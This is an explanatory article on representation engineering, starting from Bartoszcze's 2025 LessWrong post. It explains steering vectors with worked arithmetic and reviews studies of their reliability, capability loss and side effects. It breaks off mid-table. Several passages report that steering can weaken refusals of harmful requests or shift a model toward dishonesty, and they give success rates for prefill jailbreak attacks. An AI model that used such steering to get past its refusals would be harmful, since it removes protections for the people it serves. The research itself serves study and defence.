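# The 2025 post "Representation Engineering has its problems, but none seem unsolvable"

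## What does the post claim, and whose is it?

Representation engineering is a family of methods for controlling a large language model by changing the numbers it computes internally, rather than the text a user types or the weights produced by training. On 26 February 2025, Lukasz Bartoszcze published a short post titled "Representation Engineering has its problems, but none seem unsolvable" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He thinks the methods already work, grants that they go wrong in practice, and expects more research to fix them. He also used the post to announce a repository of examples and a long survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, which Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) had released two days earlier.

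The field is young and got its name from *Representation Engineering* (2023), in which Zou, Phan and colleagues described it as a "top-down" route to making AI systems transparent. The Center for AI Safety, where Zou and several of the co-authors worked, explains the phrase in a summary of the same title. Bottom-up research, usually called mechanistic interpretability, traces the connections between individual units of a network. Top-down research starts from the larger patterns that go with a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, and tries to detect and change them. In practice, researchers find how the model's internal numbers encode a concept, then change that encoding to change what the model does.

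### Steering, worked by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token, so a change to the activations at a middle layer carries through to the text the model produces.

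Steering means making such a change while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged and can be switched off. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and steering relies on the idea that some concepts may correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving the point one way would make the output more honest, and moving it the other way would make it less honest.

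Contrastive activation addition is the simplest widely used way to find a direction and push along it. The researcher collects contrastive pairs, meaning matched inputs that show a concept and its opposite (a factual answer and a made-up one to the same question, for instance), runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Write $a_i^+$ for the activation on the positive half of pair $i$ and $a_i^-$ for the negative half. With $N$ pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

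$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

To steer, the researcher takes the activation $a$ that the model computes on some new input and replaces it with

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and we wanted a steering vector for honesty from two pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The honest answers give activations (2,2) and (4,0), with mean (3,1). The dishonest ones give (1,0) and (1,2), with mean (1,1). Subtracting the means gives the steering vector (2,0). The second number varied between questions, perhaps because it tracks the topic, and averaging cancelled it out. The first pair alone would have given (1,2), which points mostly along the second number, even though that number is unrelated to honesty.

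A new input has activation (1,4). Steering at strength 1 moves it to (3,4). Steering at strength −1 moves it to (−1,4), toward dishonesty, because the same vector works in both directions. Steering at strength 10 moves it to (21,4), which is about five times as far from zero as it started and quite possibly somewhere the model's activations never go on their own. The arithmetic doesn't determine which strength or layer the researcher should use, or how many pairs to collect.

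### Bartoszcze, not Wehner

The post is by Lukasz G Bartoszcze, according to the *AI Safety Camp* topic page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The page dates the post to 19:53 UTC on 26 February 2025 and shows a modest score of 15 points. It could easily be mistaken for the work of Jan Wehner, who was also writing about representation engineering on LessWrong and released a survey three days after Bartoszcze released his.

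The other evidence fits this attribution. AI Safety Camp is a programme that brings together teams for short research projects. Its organisers list the Bartoszcze survey among the *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* and put Bartoszcze's name first, where they generally put the project lead's. In the survey, Bartoszcze and his co-authors thank the camp for its support. The post does not appear on Wehner's LessWrong profile or on the JanWehner page on GreaterWrong, although his other writing on the subject does.

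Bartoszcze also has a commercial interest in whether these problems can be solved. On Product Hunt's *Wisent* page, he introduces himself as the solo founder of Wisent, a service that lets users steer language models. He offers them "hallucination-free" AI, a phrase he also uses in the post for models that no longer make things up. Readers should probably know this when weighing his optimism, though it is not an argument against anything he writes.

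Wehner wrote an explainer, *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, then the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) and a companion post, *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering* (2025). He had four co-authors on the survey, including Sahar Abdelnabi, David Krueger and Mario Fritz, and none of the five was on Bartoszcze's team of nine. Wehner and his colleagues present theirs as the first comprehensive survey of the field, though Bartoszcze's team published one at about the same time.

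Wehner defines the field more narrowly than Bartoszcze and colleagues do, counting a method only if it both identifies a representation and steers it. He breaks every such method into a three-part pipeline, and the worked example above shows all three parts. Averaging and subtracting identifies the concept, treating the result as a vector assumes that the concept is a straight line in activation space, and adding the vector controls the model. Other methods make a different choice at one of these points, for example by changing the weights instead of the activations. Bartoszcze and colleagues also discuss probes at length, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in the activations without changing the model. They rate some forty methods by performance, compare the whole approach with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and cover models that handle images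 and video.

Wehner is more cautious than Bartoszcze about what the methods can do. The first challenge on his list is that they are unreliable, and the last is that interpreting a model from its activations "may be doomed", since researchers might be finding statistical patterns that the model never uses. He sees plenty of opportunities, but they read as a list of work to be done, with better benchmarks near the top. But Wehner is less worried about how much steering harms a model's general ability. He calls the loss small, though still worth reducing, while Bartoszcze writes in his post that performance on other tasks often degrades significantly.

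### The problems Bartoszcze admits

His post begins with problems with current language models. They state falsehoods in 3–10% of outputs, by his figure, and attackers get past the safeguards of every leading model within hours. Fine-tuning a model to suit one country's values is expensive, and doing it for each user is infeasible. He argues that representation engineering could address all of these problems by intervening directly on a model's internals. Fine-tuning also changes the internals, but nobody monitors how. He considers mechanistic interpretability valuable but too fine-grained to be necessary for useful interventions.

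Bartoszcze also makes a strategic argument for speeding up work on diagnosing and editing models, so that people can catch dangerous behaviour as the systems grow. Many people concerned about AI safety would instead like to slow AI development while safety research catches up, but Bartoszcze doubts that the leading laboratories will agree to that.

Some of his claims are very strong. He writes that by looking into the activation space "we can fully control the model behaviour", but a few paragraphs later he concedes that "cracks start to show" once you try to implement the idea. It is hard to accept both statements as written.

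He names three problems: steering a model toward one behaviour makes it worse at others, researchers choose the settings ad hoc with no theory to justify them, and it is unclear how to evaluate an intervention reliably. He adds that there are other problems, and that earlier LessWrong criticism of steering mostly still holds.

The complaint about ad hoc settings is the easiest to check, because Bartoszcze and colleagues collected the settings that different research groups used. Some groups built a steering vector from a single contrastive pair, others from 30 pairs, and others from as many as 10,000 examples. For models of seven or eight billion parameters, groups that changed one layer usually picked the 15th or 16th. Others changed a run of layers, such as the 12th to the 24th, and a few changed all of them. Groups often chose a setting because an earlier paper had used it. Reported steering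 strengths range from 0.25 to 4, and some groups searched for whichever value worked best.

Those strengths are hard to compare because $\alpha$ multiplies $v$ in the formula, and the length of $v$ depends on the examples, the layer and the model. Strength 2 with the vector (2,0) moves an activation as far as strength 4 with the vector (1,0). So a strength of 4 in one paper may move activations less than a strength of 0.25 in another, and readers can't tell unless both papers give the lengths of their vectors. The survey calls for standard practice here, noting that without it someone has to run a computationally demanding brute-force search over the settings for each new model and concept.

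In the middle of this list, Bartoszcze asks a more basic question of his own: "What even is a representation?" A few careful experiments could supply a missing table of recommended settings, but more experiments of the same kind may not help much if researchers don't know what they are looking for when they look for honesty in a model.

### Why he is optimistic anyway

Bartoszcze does not lay out his case in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

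1. A language model is a function with a finite number of parts, and people can study and control such a thing.
2. Useful abstractions are enough. A mechanic can repair a car's radiator without knowing about the atoms in the engine.
3. Superposition, which now stands in the way of a full explanation of these models, may ease as they grow.
4. New techniques already reduce the problems in part.

Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. In the two-number model above, only two directions can be at right angles. If honesty lies along (1,0) and an unrelated feature, such as formality, lies along (1,1), then pushing the activation toward honesty also moves it partway toward formality. Bartoszcze thinks larger models may have room for every feature. In *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering*, Wehner treats the same overlap as a persistent source of interference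 and does not predict that it will go away.

The post gives no examples of the new techniques, but the survey gives many, including methods that apply a vector only when the input seems to need it and methods that adjust the vector's strength as the text progresses. Experiments are needed to find out how much they help.

The mechanic analogy is the most persuasive part of the post, and people do fix things they do not fully understand. But a radiator was designed as a distinct part with one job, and the mechanic knows it is there before opening the bonnet. A steering vector is an abstraction that a researcher has inferred from a set of examples, and it may not match anything so well defined. The same worry appears in a follow-up post, *What I am working on right now and why*, which is evidently also by Bartoszcze, since its author mentions having just written a very long survey of representation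 engineering. He considers a vector meant to reduce false answers, computed from part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If the vector helps less on the same questions in Spanish, he writes, then it captured "trustworthiness, in English, for this particular sample". He did not report running the test.

The remaining premise, about finite parts, can be assessed without an experiment. It is true, and it is a reasonable reply to people who hold that language models must always remain black boxes, but it offers little help in controlling them. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible combinations of layers to steer. Testing them all at one second each would take about 136 years, even without varying the strength or the examples. Researchers avoid this by trying a handful of layers, which is sensible if that is enough to find a good setting. That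 depends on how regular the model's behaviour is, and having finitely many parts does not guarantee regularity.

Complete knowledge of the parts would not settle the matter either. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits, is a small program that anyone can read in full. Yet cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly work out which input will produce a chosen output. Language models are much easier to work with, because nobody built them to resist control and their computations are smooth enough that calculus can show which small change to an activation would make a given word more likely. But these advantages do not follow from the models being finite. Making a model honest also takes much more than making one word more likely in one sentence, because a direction computed from some examples has to keep working on inputs that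 nobody tried.

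## Why does steering work on some inputs and fail on others?

Wehner et al.'s *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* describes three ways in which steering is unreliable. A small change in settings can undo the effect, a vector that works on average can still shift the model's behavior the wrong way on some inputs, and steering hardly affects some concepts. Other researchers have tried to explain and fix these failures, mostly in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

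### Layer, strength and number of pairs

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much strength matters by steering three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) toward 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a caring peer. The tests used 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. Another language model then judged whether each answer showed the concept and still made sense as a reply. As the strength increases, the success rate first rises because more answers show the concept, then falls because answers stop addressing the question. Across all strengths tested, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

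Some concepts can be steered well at a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase takes the steering from too weak to too strong. Using one strength for every concept therefore works poorly, and even using the same strength for every prompt makes steering fail on some prompts where a different strength would have worked.

To address this, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the activations during the first few tokens of an answer, whether the steering would turn out too weak, too strong or about right. Their search then generates full answers only at the most promising strengths and stops when the judge accepts one. With at most 20 attempts per prompt, it succeeded about 98% as often as a search through every strength, while generating about 11% as much text. That is a large reduction for a researcher, but anyone using the method in a product would still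 need to generate several drafts and have a second model grade them.

Studies disagree about how much the best layer for steering varies. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the best layer was very stable across datasets, so they used the 13th layer of a Llama 2 model and the 21st of a Qwen 1.5 model throughout. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. In some models, no layer worked.

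However, the three methods that Da Silva and colleagues tested differ from the steering vectors described so far. DoLa adds no vector. It compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those that an earlier layer would give, and favours words whose probability has risen. The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, use vectors taken from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The researcher puts the vector into the model's activations to try to get the model to do the task without seeing the examples.

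Their results are still relevant to Bartoszcze's complaint about ad hoc settings. At the default strength, in only 20% of the combinations of model and task did function vectors reach 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Searching over strengths and over the number of model components used to build the vector raised this to 52%. Tuning therefore matters a great deal, but in about a quarter of combinations even the best settings did not recover half of the accuracy. DoLa, which they tried on ten models, clearly improved truthfulness only for the original Llama and for Pythia, and it made the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 worse. Task vectors did better, working decently on all seven of the models with 13 billion parameters or more.

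Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely between draws. Vectors from 200 to 500 examples were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction), though a stable vector can still be the wrong one. On this evidence, a single pair is far too few, and 10,000 examples are probably more than necessary.

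Wehner and colleagues compared published results on many of the other choices. Taking the difference between the two means did best in six of the seven studies that compared ways of computing a vector. They found no clear answer on which token to read the activations from or how to word the training prompts. Adding the vector at every token steers more strongly than adding it only at the first, but it also lowers text quality more. They conclude that steering many layers is better than steering one, but say they know of no experiments proving it.

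Bartoszcze and colleagues concede in their survey that, if concepts are not straight lines in activation space, settings that work for one problem may not carry over to others, and a general-purpose intervention may be impossible. This worry is more serious than the one in Bartoszcze's post, where the lack of theory sounds like a gap that more research would fill.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

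Suppose we steer a model toward honesty on ten yes-or-no questions. For each question we take the model's score for the honest answer, subtract its score for the dishonest one, and record how much steering changes the result:

+2.0, +1.8, +1.5, +1.2, +1.0, +0.8, +0.7, −0.5, −0.9, −1.6

The vector made the model less inclined to answer honestly on three of the ten questions, even though the average change of +0.6 makes the vector look effective. Turning up the strength doesn't help on those three. If the effects grow in proportion, doubling the strength raises the average to +1.2 but also doubles the declines on those questions.

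Tan and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen 1.5 model with 14 billion, and 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. They computed a vector from 40% of each dataset and tested it on another 50%, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line through the results for each input and called its slope "steerability". A negative slope means more steering produces less of the behaviour. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes.

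Steering's success depended partly on which letter marked the desired answer. The model had to answer A or B, and some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, others when it was B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in their training data, but this did not prevent the bias. The bias explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

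Braun and colleagues looked for a more general cause, using 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama 2 model. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They propose that this happens because the contrastive pairs point in different directions.

The two-number model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its honesty vector, (2,0), was the average of the differences within two pairs, (1,2) and (3,−2). The second numbers have opposite signs, but both first numbers are positive, so adding the vector moves both questions toward honesty. If the differences had been (5,1) and (−1,−1), the average would still be (2,0). But in the second pair the honest answer has the lower first number, so adding the vector would move questions like that one toward dishonesty. The vector alone doesn't reveal this problem, and more pairs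 from the same mixture would only make the average more stable.

Steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way in datasets where the pairs matched their average more closely, and in datasets where the positive and negative activations formed two separate clusters along the vector. These results compare whole datasets on one model, so they are less useful for explaining why steering fails on a particular question than for explaining why some behaviours are harder to steer.

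Better data is the natural remedy, and Wehner and colleagues recommend working on it. Rewording the prompts is probably not enough. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none clearly did best. The vectors from different formats performed about equally well even though some were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. It is hard to see how each could be the single direction for a behaviour, so Bartoszcze's question about what a representation is seems like a good one.

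Another remedy, which some newer methods use, is to adjust whether and how strongly to steer based on the input. This should help with inputs where the model already behaves as desired, on which Wehner and colleagues note that steering can backfire. It would not fix the second pair above, because (2,0) is the wrong direction for that question at any positive strength. The method would have to leave that question unsteered or switch to another vector. Some methods combine several vectors in proportions that depend on the input.

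### Concepts that hardly respond

When steering moves about half of the inputs one way and the rest the other way by similar amounts, the average effect is close to zero and the concept looks unsteerable. Tan and colleagues found many behaviours like this. The datasets that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), so they attribute most of the difficulty to the dataset rather than the model. The examples in the dataset may be poor, or the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction in either model, in which case better examples would not help much.

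Researchers can at least predict which vectors are likely to fail. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, which measures how far apart the positive and negative averages are. The denominator is the sum of the total variances within the positive and negative examples. The ratio is high when the two sets of examples form tight clusters that are far apart. Across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that agreement between pairs and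 separation between clusters predict successful steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial data in which they knew the true direction. In that data, the ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched that direction. For real models, their evidence is only a correlation on multiple-choice questions.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 families of concepts, separates two reasons steering can fail. No method can steer a concept at a layer where it is not yet present. If the concept is present but not represented linearly, taking the difference in means fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.

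Predicting whether steering will work saves effort, but it doesn't make a concept steerable. For that, researchers can train the vector instead of computing an average. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RePS, which starts with two answers to the same request, one that contains the concept and one that does not. RePS adjusts the vector until adding it makes the model more likely to give the answer with the concept, and removing that direction makes the model more likely to give the other. An earlier preference method, BiPO, does something similar but keeps the steered model close to its original behavior. Wu and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people usually steer a model toward things it would rarely do.

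They tested the vectors on Google's Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the request and reading fluently, and they combined the scores. "Ordinary training" here means training the vector to reproduce answers that contain the concept, without comparing them with answers that don't.

| How the vector was made | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
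|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.32 | no score |
| BiPO | 0.20 | 0.22 | no score |
| Ordinary training | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| RePS | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

Trained vectors did far better than averaged ones, but most of the gain came from ordinary training. Training on preferences added about 0.1 on the smaller models and 0.04 on the largest, and BiPO did worse than simple averaging. Training also brings back the problem of choosing settings. Wu and colleagues ran 72 trials on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones for each combination of method and training objective, to choose the layer, learning rate and so on. The scores are averages, so they don't show how many inputs are still steered the wrong way.

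### New prompts, longer answers and Spanish

A vector also has to work on text unlike the examples it came from. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, but the effect was smaller on average, particularly in Qwen. They generalised better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and altered prompts. This is a problem because steering is often used to get behaviour that the model does not normally show.

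Less is known about steering long answers. Wehner and colleagues cite early evidence that vectors made from short answers do not steer long ones well. The experiments by the Tan, Braun and Bhattarai teams all measured a choice between two fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about page-length text. Wu and colleagues scored written answers, with a limit of 768 tokens on their larger models.

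Bartoszcze proposes testing a more demanding kind of generalisation by trying an English truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA in Spanish. He hopes to find a "universal representation" that would work across languages and benchmarks, even in a cipher made up on the spot.

As he describes it, the test could mislead. A vector might help less in Spanish because the model is harder to steer in Spanish by any means. The fix is to compute a second vector from Spanish examples and compare the two. Tan and colleagues already had a measure for this, which they called relative steerability:

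$$\frac{\text{effect of the English vector on Spanish questions}}{\text{effect of the Spanish vector on Spanish questions}}$$

If the English vector raises the score in Spanish by 4 points and the Spanish vector raises it by 5, the ratio of these gains is 0.8, so most of the effect has carried over. If both raise it by 4, none of the effect was lost, even if the English vector raised the score in English by 8. Bartoszcze writes that the theory needed to measure the distance from a universal concept is missing, but this ratio would be enough for his experiment.

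Data exist for testing whether truthfulness steering works across languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides a professional translation of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician, and reports that 12 models differed less in truthfulness between languages than expected. The closest steering results are for other concepts and are fairly encouraging. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the sentiment vectors for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian in a Llama 3.2 model each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with a shared multilingual vector. Some of that similarity may be automatic if the shared vector was derived from the same languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) provides better evidence because it measures the vectors' effects. Vectors from one language raised the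 average rate of figures of speech such as irony and metaphor in other languages from 12.1% to 20.4%.

*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports, however, that transfer weakens as the model's representations of two languages grow further apart, and that vectors work best on data resembling their training data. Mixing languages in the training data may help. In *SteerEval* (2026), which uses steering to improve automatic scoring of summaries, a single vector shared across languages worked better than language-specific ones on an 8-billion-parameter model. For Russian and Turkish, the language-specific vectors made scoring worse than no steering, while the shared vector made it better. This is probably because averaging over several languages cancels out what is specific to each, as averaging over questions cancelled out the topic in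 the two-number example.

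## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering can produce the intended behaviour and still change the model in other ways. One is capability loss, where the model gets worse in general and may write clumsier text or fail more maths problems. Another is spillover, where a different concept shifts along with the intended one. For example, a model steered to be more cheerful may also refuse fewer harmful requests. A model can show a lot of spillover even when its test scores hardly change.

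### How much ability does a model lose?

Bartoszcze thinks the loss is often significant. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner and his co-authors, calls it "rather small" and cites five papers as evidence that steering has little impact on capabilities. It later cites one of the five, *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) by Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, as evidence that steering harms text quality.

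*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, tested a steered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. They steered the model at one layer, at strengths of 1 and −1. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was the average probability the model gave to the correct one. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Across seven behaviours, the steered model scored between 0.57 and 0.65, which they considered no significant change.

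Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test, though. The unsteered model scored only 0.13 above that, and the worst vector removed nearly half of that margin. Subtracting a vector lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours, while adding one raised it slightly for five. The loss is small partly because Rimsky and colleagues had already ruled out larger steering strengths, which both GPT-4 and human readers found made the text worse.

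Stickland and colleagues steered 21 layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at once to make it more cautious, then had it answer the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, which GPT-4 marks out of 10. The score fell from 6.53 without steering to 6.24 at strength 0.25, 6.05 at 0.5 and 4.67 at 0.75. They estimate that losing one point is roughly equivalent to halving the computation used to pre-train the model. The milder strengths reduced the score less but brought little benefit. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. This worked 92% of the time without steering, 86% at strength 0.5 and 74% at 0.75.

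Steering strength and the number of layers explain part of the gap between these two papers, and the task probably explains much of the rest. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but each token in a long answer also depends on all the steered text before it, so small errors can build up.

The choice of test matters even at a fixed strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, it used the most effective strength that kept the estimated loss within 3 percentage points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. The multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed this fall, though its exact size is uncertain because Raj used only 64 maths problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.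 *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) checked MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and found changes typically below 5%, though one reached 12.3 points.

"Rather small" is therefore a fair description of the side effects of gentle steering when they are measured with knowledge questions. It is too optimistic when the steering is strong enough to change behaviour much, or when the model has to reason or write at length. When Raj tightened his limit to 1 point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of 56 cases.

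Pushing harder probably does more damage because the later layers learned during training to process activations from a certain region. A large push, unlike a small one, moves the activation too far from that region for those layers to process it properly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this idea, but the model assumes that ability decays with distance, so it isn't an independent test. Raj's data fit the idea well. The longer the push was relative to the usual length of an activation, the worse his models became at predicting ordinary text (a rank correlation of 0.82).

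### Why do other concepts change too?

Wehner and colleagues collected three cases in which steering had side effects. Steering a model toward happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness made it less helpful, and steering gender awareness could increase bias about age.

The contrastive pairs may cause some of this. To build their caution vector, Stickland and colleagues used requests such as how to hotwire a car, with a refusal as the good answer and instructions as the bad one. The two answers differ as consistently in whether the model helps at all as they do in harmfulness. Averaging over the pairs can't cancel either difference, so the vector contains both and could easily make a model less helpful. Adding pairs in which refusing a harmless request is the bad answer would probably reduce the problem.

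Superposition can cause spillover even when the pairs are perfect, because the directions overlap. If the honesty and formality directions each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.2, pushing the activation 8 units along the honesty direction also moves it 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 units along the formality direction.

The cosine alone predicts spillover poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model rate every answer for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, an average of 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, at strengths where the text had not yet broken down. Random directions moved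 the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance cannot explain the spillover. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, from brief answers to elaborate ones.

Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, and Raj also found only a weak link. Similarity can't explain all of the variation, because the cosine between two behaviours is the same whichever one the researcher steers, but the effects often differ. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The 1.6 in the example measures how far the activation moves at one layer, and later layers may amplify that movement, be unaffected by it or reverse its effect.

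Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating, from unsteered text, how a change at one layer usually carries through to a layer four or five further on. They then used probes to identify which behaviours it would affect there. For the side effects they flagged as large, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would get stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of cases. They also found that a low cosine with the refusal direction, which researchers commonly check for, is no evidence that a vector is safe.

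### Steering several concepts at once

With several vectors, the overlaps add up. If a researcher pushes by $\alpha_i$ along each direction $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between directions $i$ and $j$, the movement along another direction $j$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i c_{ij}$$

Suppose three vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with formality. Moving the activation 8 units along each vector then moves it a total of 4.8 units toward formality. If one of the cosines is −0.2 instead, the total is only 1.6. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn in their survey that one intervention may boost the effect of another or nullify it.

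The combined push also gets longer as vectors are added. Four vectors at right angles to one another, each 8 units long, add up to a push 16 units long. Steering several concepts at once can therefore take the activation out of its usual region, even if the concepts don't overlap.

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tried to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on five traits, including short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. They tried eight ways of merging the five vectors into one, mostly without success. The effects were often smaller than with separate vectors, some were the opposite of what was intended, and only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction.

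Putting each vector in its own layer, from the 11th to the 15th, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they did when steered alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less strongly and less consistently. The fifth trait, political sycophancy, didn't respond even when steered alone. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points at steering strengths of 1 and −1. But a model has a limited number of layers, and steering works well in only some of them, so this method won't work for dozens of concepts.

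### Will larger models have room for every feature?

Bartoszcze hopes that superposition will ease as models grow. Whether it does depends on how the number of features, $N$, compares with the number of dimensions, $d$. However a model arranges its $N$ directions, their overlaps must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N}{d} - 1$$

The left side is the total squared overlap between one feature and all the others, averaged over the features. Three directions spaced evenly around the two-number model have cosines of −0.5 with one another, so each has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the minimum of 3/2 − 1. If the features don't outnumber the dimensions, they can all be at right angles to one another, and the minimum is zero. If they do, doubling the dimensions doesn't lower $N/d$ when the number of features doubles too.

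The number of dimensions also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has ten times as many parameters as the 7-billion one, but only twice as many dimensions per layer (8,192 instead of 4,096). Larger models store more information, and training favours storing another feature whenever it helps predictions more than the overlap hurts them. If the number of features grew in proportion to the parameters, $N/d$ would be five times as high in the larger model, and superposition would get worse.

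Bartoszcze could reply that the overlap between any two features may still shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192. Steering toward honesty might then disturb more features, but each of them less.

The little evidence on scale and side effects doesn't support his hope. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and averaged eleven side effects into one score. A-PSR, a trained method that adjusts the steering strength at each token, scored 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, where its intended effect was slightly stronger. Two models are too few to show a trend, and superposition is only one cause of side effects.

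### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy, and the one Bartoszcze favours, is to steer only when needed. He has proposed a system that would choose the intervention for each query, with the most important vectors stored in advance, and he expects it to need a lot of computation. Stickland and colleagues tested something simpler, a classifier that turns steering on only for prompts that look unsafe. A small probe on the model's own activations added almost no computation but wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench prompts. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged none of them but roughly doubled the total number of parameters. On a set of harmful requests and attacks, the probe flagged 67% and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%, partly because some of the requests were not clearly harmful. Answers to ordinary prompts were much better than with constant steering, but protection was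 slightly weaker.

A badly placed condition for steering can lower a model's general performance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method steered text that needed no correction, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. With another method in the same experiments, the score stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model's.

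Stickland's team also trained the model to tolerate steering, a technique they call KL-then-steer:

1. Build steering vectors from sentences about bad concepts, such as crime, and harmless ones, such as tennis.
2. Give the model ordinary questions and add one of these vectors at a random strength, leaving some batches unsteered.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model's next-token probabilities stay close to those of the original, unsteered model.
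4. After many repetitions, steer the trained model in use.

They found that steering still works on jailbreak prompts, which look quite different from the ordinary questions in the training data, so the training doesn't seem to teach the model to ignore steering altogether. In the attack shown in the table, the attacker writes the start of the answer.

| Steering strength | Original model: MT-Bench | Original model: attack succeeds | Trained model: MT-Bench | Trained model: attack succeeds |
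|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% | 6.63 | 90% |
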